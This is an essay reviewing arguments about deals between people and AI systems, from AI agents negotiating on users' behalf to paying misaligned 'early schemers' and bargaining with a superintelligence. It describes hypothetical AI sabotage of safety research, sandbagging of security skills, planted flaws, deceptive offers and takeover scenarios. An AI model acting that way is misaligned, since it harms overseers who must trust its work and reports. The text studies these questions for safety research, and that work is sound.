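An honest maker also has to decide how hard its agents should bargain. In October 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should represent people in negotiations. Two people with knowledge of the talks said the company wanted to understand how lawyers behave when they negotiate. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

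When Haiku sold the bicycle, the buyer's agent got it for $38, though the same buyer had paid $65 when Opus sold it. If the buyer's agent had not taken advantage of a weak opponent, the seller would have received up to $27 more without having to check anything. That protection would be especially valuable to people who can't judge a deal or choose a good agent. But the money would come from the buyer, who relied on his agent just as much and couldn't tell a scrupulous agent from one that was bad at bargaining.

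Clients accept some restraint from lawyers partly because professional rules define what a lawyer owes each side, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Anthropic wrote in its report on Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Until they do, a developer that wants its agents to show similar restraint could at least publish the rule they follow, so that clients know what an agent won't do for them before they hire it.

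## Arguments about deals between people and far more capable AI

Nobody has yet observed a deal between people and an AI far more capable than they are, so the evidence about such deals consists of arguments that are no stronger than their premises.

The most detailed proposals concern an earlier stage, when an AI can do harm but is too weak to take control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and secretly sabotages their safety research. The AI has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control and expects to be replaced by a more capable successor, probably with different goals. The company would donate money to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its sabotage and help make the successor safe.

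The argument for such a deal is that both sides lose if the successor takes over and each has something the other can use, so some exchange would leave both better off. Even if that is true, they may not manage to make the exchange.

### Barriers to a trade

A deal may offer an AI too little for it to accept. A company can offer money or computing time, but it can't commit future governments to give an AI a share of the world's resources. If abilities grow quickly, there may also be only a short period when developers can't control an AI without paying it but can still afford a payment that would satisfy it.

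People may also be unable to make a credible promise to an AI. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own property or sue. Even if a company put money in an account and gave the AI the password, someone could later take the money back.

Finally, people may be unable to verify the AI's promises soon enough. If it promises never to seize power, they may need years to find out whether the promise was sincere.

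Distrust can eliminate a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose an AI would do a job for 60, and the job is worth 100 to the company. If they trust each other completely, any price from 60 to 100 works. If each thinks the other has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the AI will accept no less than a promised 120 and the company will pay at most 50, so no price works. If the AI's minimum were 20 instead of 60, prices from 40 to 50 would still work, so a deal is possible despite some distrust if the gains are large enough.

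Checking solves the problem more directly. If the company can check the job at delivery and pays only for finished work, its limit returns to 100. If the AI is also sure of immediate payment that nobody can take back, its minimum returns to 60.

### What people can check at delivery

Suppose an AI has been hiding its skill at finding security flaws. It has solved 20 of 100 test problems, and the company offers to pay it for showing what it can do. Without further training, it solves 90. Staff can check the answers, and the jump is strong evidence that the AI was holding back, so they don't need to understand its motives or trust what it says.

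An AI could agree to do a year of honest research on how to make later AIs safe, but a company would find it hard to check that the research was honest. If the company's researchers can't tell sound work from subtly flawed work, they may discover the flaws only after relying on it. A promise not to seize power is even harder to check, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would behave well in the meantime.

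A company can only partly check some of the information it buys from an AI. If the AI reports 12 flaws that it planted in the company's software, engineers can reproduce each one, but they can't tell whether there is a thirteenth. Buyers have the same problem with traps planted in derivatives. Evidence can also be ambiguous. An AI might hand over a phrase that makes its copies misbehave and claim it is their secret signal for a revolt, when it is a trick the AI invented to earn the payment.

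Redwood Research suggests holding most of the payment in escrow until people have better tools for judging what the AI did. Suppose the AI values secret sabotage at 10 and would lose a payment of 100 if later judges caught it. It does better by being honest if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 10%. But the AI has to trust people to pay it years later, so escrow protects people by moving the risk to the AI. An AI that is expert in AI research may also know which work nobody will ever be able to check.

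### When the AI cannot check the offer

People control much of what an AI sees, so the AI is the weaker party when it has to judge whether an offer is real. Suppose a company offers its AI shares in ten years' time if a panel of judges decides that it behaved well. A colleague proposes showing the AI forged contracts and keeping the shares. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a post from November 2025, turns this into a general argument:

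1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI can't tell apart from it.
2. The AI will therefore behave the same way under both.
3. The deceptive offer costs less.
4. If two offers produce the same behaviour, the company should choose the cheaper one.

By this argument, a rational company never makes an honest offer. An AI that follows this reasoning will ignore every offer, so deceptive offers fail too, and both sides lose a deal that would have helped them.

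People already make deceptive offers of this kind. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some users made that promise without intending to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe and condemn this practice in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

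One reader of the post doubted that a company could forge a convincing offer, citing a test in which the word "the" in an instruction about unread emails made Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspect that the scenario was invented. The test only modestly supports this doubt, because researchers have also implanted false beliefs in models by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents, and the method worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones.

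Forging the evidence may also cost more than honesty. Suppose honesty means giving up shares worth 100, while forgery costs 30. If there is a 20% chance that the AI detects the forgery and secretly does 500 worth of damage, the expected cost of forgery is 130. If the chance is only 5%, the expected cost falls to 55, which is less than the cost of honesty.

The fourth premise leaves out everyone else who might find out, including later AIs. A company that expects to make many deals has a reason to protect its record. But a record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that the company will keep a very large one, especially if it won't need the AI's trust afterwards.

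The first premise also fails for some kinds of reward. If an AI wants an hour of computing time to work on a problem of its own, it receives the reward by using the hour, which leaves little to fake. So the argument is strongest against promises of distant rewards, and both sides are safest when they exchange things they can check immediately.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops an idea from Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* and sets out how a company might make its longer promises believable. The company would reserve special tags for statements it guarantees to be honest, with narrow exceptions such as some security tests. It would stop outsiders from using the tags, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report each quarter. The AI would still have to believe the policy was real, but a policy that the company adopted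 early and that many people discussed online would be hard to forge. This weakens the premise that deception is easier.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep its word

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a larger bargain. People let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, and it promises to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. They argue that people should refuse:

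1. A superintelligence will keep the promise only if it values keeping promises or gains by it.
2. Training is unlikely to give it a lasting, human-like sense of honour.
3. Once it is in control, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise.
4. People can't tell in advance which AIs would keep such a promise, so an AI doesn't have to be one of them to be released.

The fourth premise is about what the AI could gain by being trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to a used-car buyer who can't tell good cars from bad. A clever seller who notices this will bring out a broken car.

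Agents that can read each other's minds could avoid this problem. The institute's researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. People can't do the same with a young AI, because they would have to work out the decisions of the superintelligence it later becomes.

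The argument depends heavily on the second premise, since even a modest wish to keep promises might be enough if people asked for only a tiny share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's preferences about promises would probably be strange, and that flourishing people are unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. They argue mainly by analogy with human evolution, in which people developed an instinct against cheating because it was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when cheating would benefit them. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals but expect this to change as the AI becomes superintelligent. Their prediction is a serious reason for caution, but nobody has been able to test it.

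Their historical evidence is mixed. Europeans broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. The third premise might also fail if several AIs of similar strength could punish one another. Better methods of reading an AI's mind could undermine the fourth. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such methods technically possible but far beyond present understanding.

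The argument doesn't rule out buying evidence from an early AI, because people can check that evidence before they pay. It also leaves open whether the terms are fair. An AI might offer people 90% of the universe and then give them nothing, or it might keep every promise but write terms whose consequences no person could foresee. Even a contract that guarantees people a minimum, such as a share of output, is worthless if nobody can enforce it.

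### Institutions built for comparable minds

People usually rely on courts, regulators and auditors to hold a stronger party to its obligations. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such institutions may not work for a far more capable AI. They protect people by letting someone follow the stronger party's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions, and each of these requires a mind roughly comparable to the stronger party's. If none of the AI's overseers can understand its reasoning, all three checks fail at once.

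Legislators can question and replace a central bank's governor even if the bank explains its reasoning badly. Suppose three such checks on an AI each miss one abuse in five. Fewer than 1% of abuses get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if they all miss the same abuses because none of the overseers understands the AI.

Rost tests an imagined AI with limited authority over matters such as treaty compliance against six criteria, and finds that it would fail four of them however it was designed. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the tendency of its powers to spread and the danger of depending on a single system. The other two would need new political theory, since citizens couldn't assess the reasons for the AI's decisions and would have no real power to contest the decisions.

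Rost also distinguishes secret reasoning from reasoning that people can't follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk-scoring program called COMPAS, whose developer treated its workings as a trade secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help with reasoning people can't understand.

The analysis assumes a single AI that at least tries to carry out its mandate, so a hostile one would be worse and several rival ones might be better. Rost considers the objection that an AI defined as incomprehensible is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests. This shows that not everything fails them, but the AI's failure still depends largely on how it is defined. The argument is also weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with certificates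 or rival experts who expose each other's errors. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results.

### How much communication agreement takes

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AIs would have to tell each other to agree about many objectives. In the model, each of N parties starts with its own beliefs about how well each of M objectives is being met, on a scale from 0 to 1. The parties exchange messages until, with high probability, any two parties' estimates for each objective differ by at most ε.

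Nayebi proves that for some sets of objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Ten times as many objectives require ten times as much communication, and doubling the number of parties quadruples the amount required. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that every party has unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the parties are rational and honest and that no message gets garbled. Real negotiations, in which a party may lie, should generally be harder.

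This minimum can be small. With two parties, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, which is a page or two of text. The minimum becomes impractically large if there are astronomically many objectives, as there might be in a full account of human values.

Nayebi gets a much higher minimum for a narrower class of methods, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the parties first reconcile their starting assumptions. This minimum also grows with the number of situations an objective covers. With a million situations and starting beliefs 0.1 apart on Nayebi's measure, the same example takes about 400 million bits. For parties with limited computing power, the estimate for one method exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even with two parties and one objective. That estimate is an upper limit for that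 method alone, so a better method might need far less.

A deal also requires less than agreement in this sense. A farmer and a workshop can settle on a price without agreeing about what the machine is worth. Nayebi's result is a good reason to negotiate over a short list of objectives, but it doesn't show that people can't check whether a particular deal leaves them better off.

### Fairness from goodwill and from bargaining power

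*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* distinguishes two reasons for sharing with an AI, which lead to different ideas of a fair deal. People might share even with an AI they completely controlled, because they care about its welfare or think it deserves something. They might also share because both sides have some power, in which case the terms depend on what each could get without a deal.

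Suppose people and an AI could fight over resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 10 of that value on average. If each side cares only about the average amount it ends up with, avoiding the fight creates a surplus of 10. In the table, the two sides split that surplus equally.

| AI's chance of winning | Expected without a deal: AI / people | With a deal: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 / 85.5 | 9.5 / 90.5 |
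| 20% | 18 / 72 | 23 / 77 |
| 99.9% | 89.9 / 0.1 | 94.9 / 5.1 |

In the last row, people would be better off accepting any amount above 0.1, so a much better bargainer might leave them with little more than that.

The terms also depend on the AI's claimed chance of winning, which people can't easily check. An AI with a 5% chance could more than double its share by persuading them that the chance is 20%. To prove that its chance really was 20%, an AI would have to reveal plans that people could then block. *Agenda* suggests that each side send a trusted AI delegate to a sealed negotiation. Only the outcome would be released, and the delegates' memories would then be erased. People would still need a loyal delegate that was capable enough to judge the other side's evidence.

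If fairness is based on bargaining power, a party can get more by making threats, as it can under Nash's bargaining rule. By the same logic, better security lets people concede less in a deal, because it reduces what the AI could gain by fighting.

Goodwill doesn't depend on either side's odds of winning, but the weaker party can't enforce it. At present, it is mostly people who can offer it. If a company grants an AI's inexpensive wishes unconditionally, it can no longer offer to grant them in exchange for something, though it may still think granting them is right. If AI became far more capable than people, people's bargaining power might secure them very little, and they would get more only if the AI wanted them to have it.
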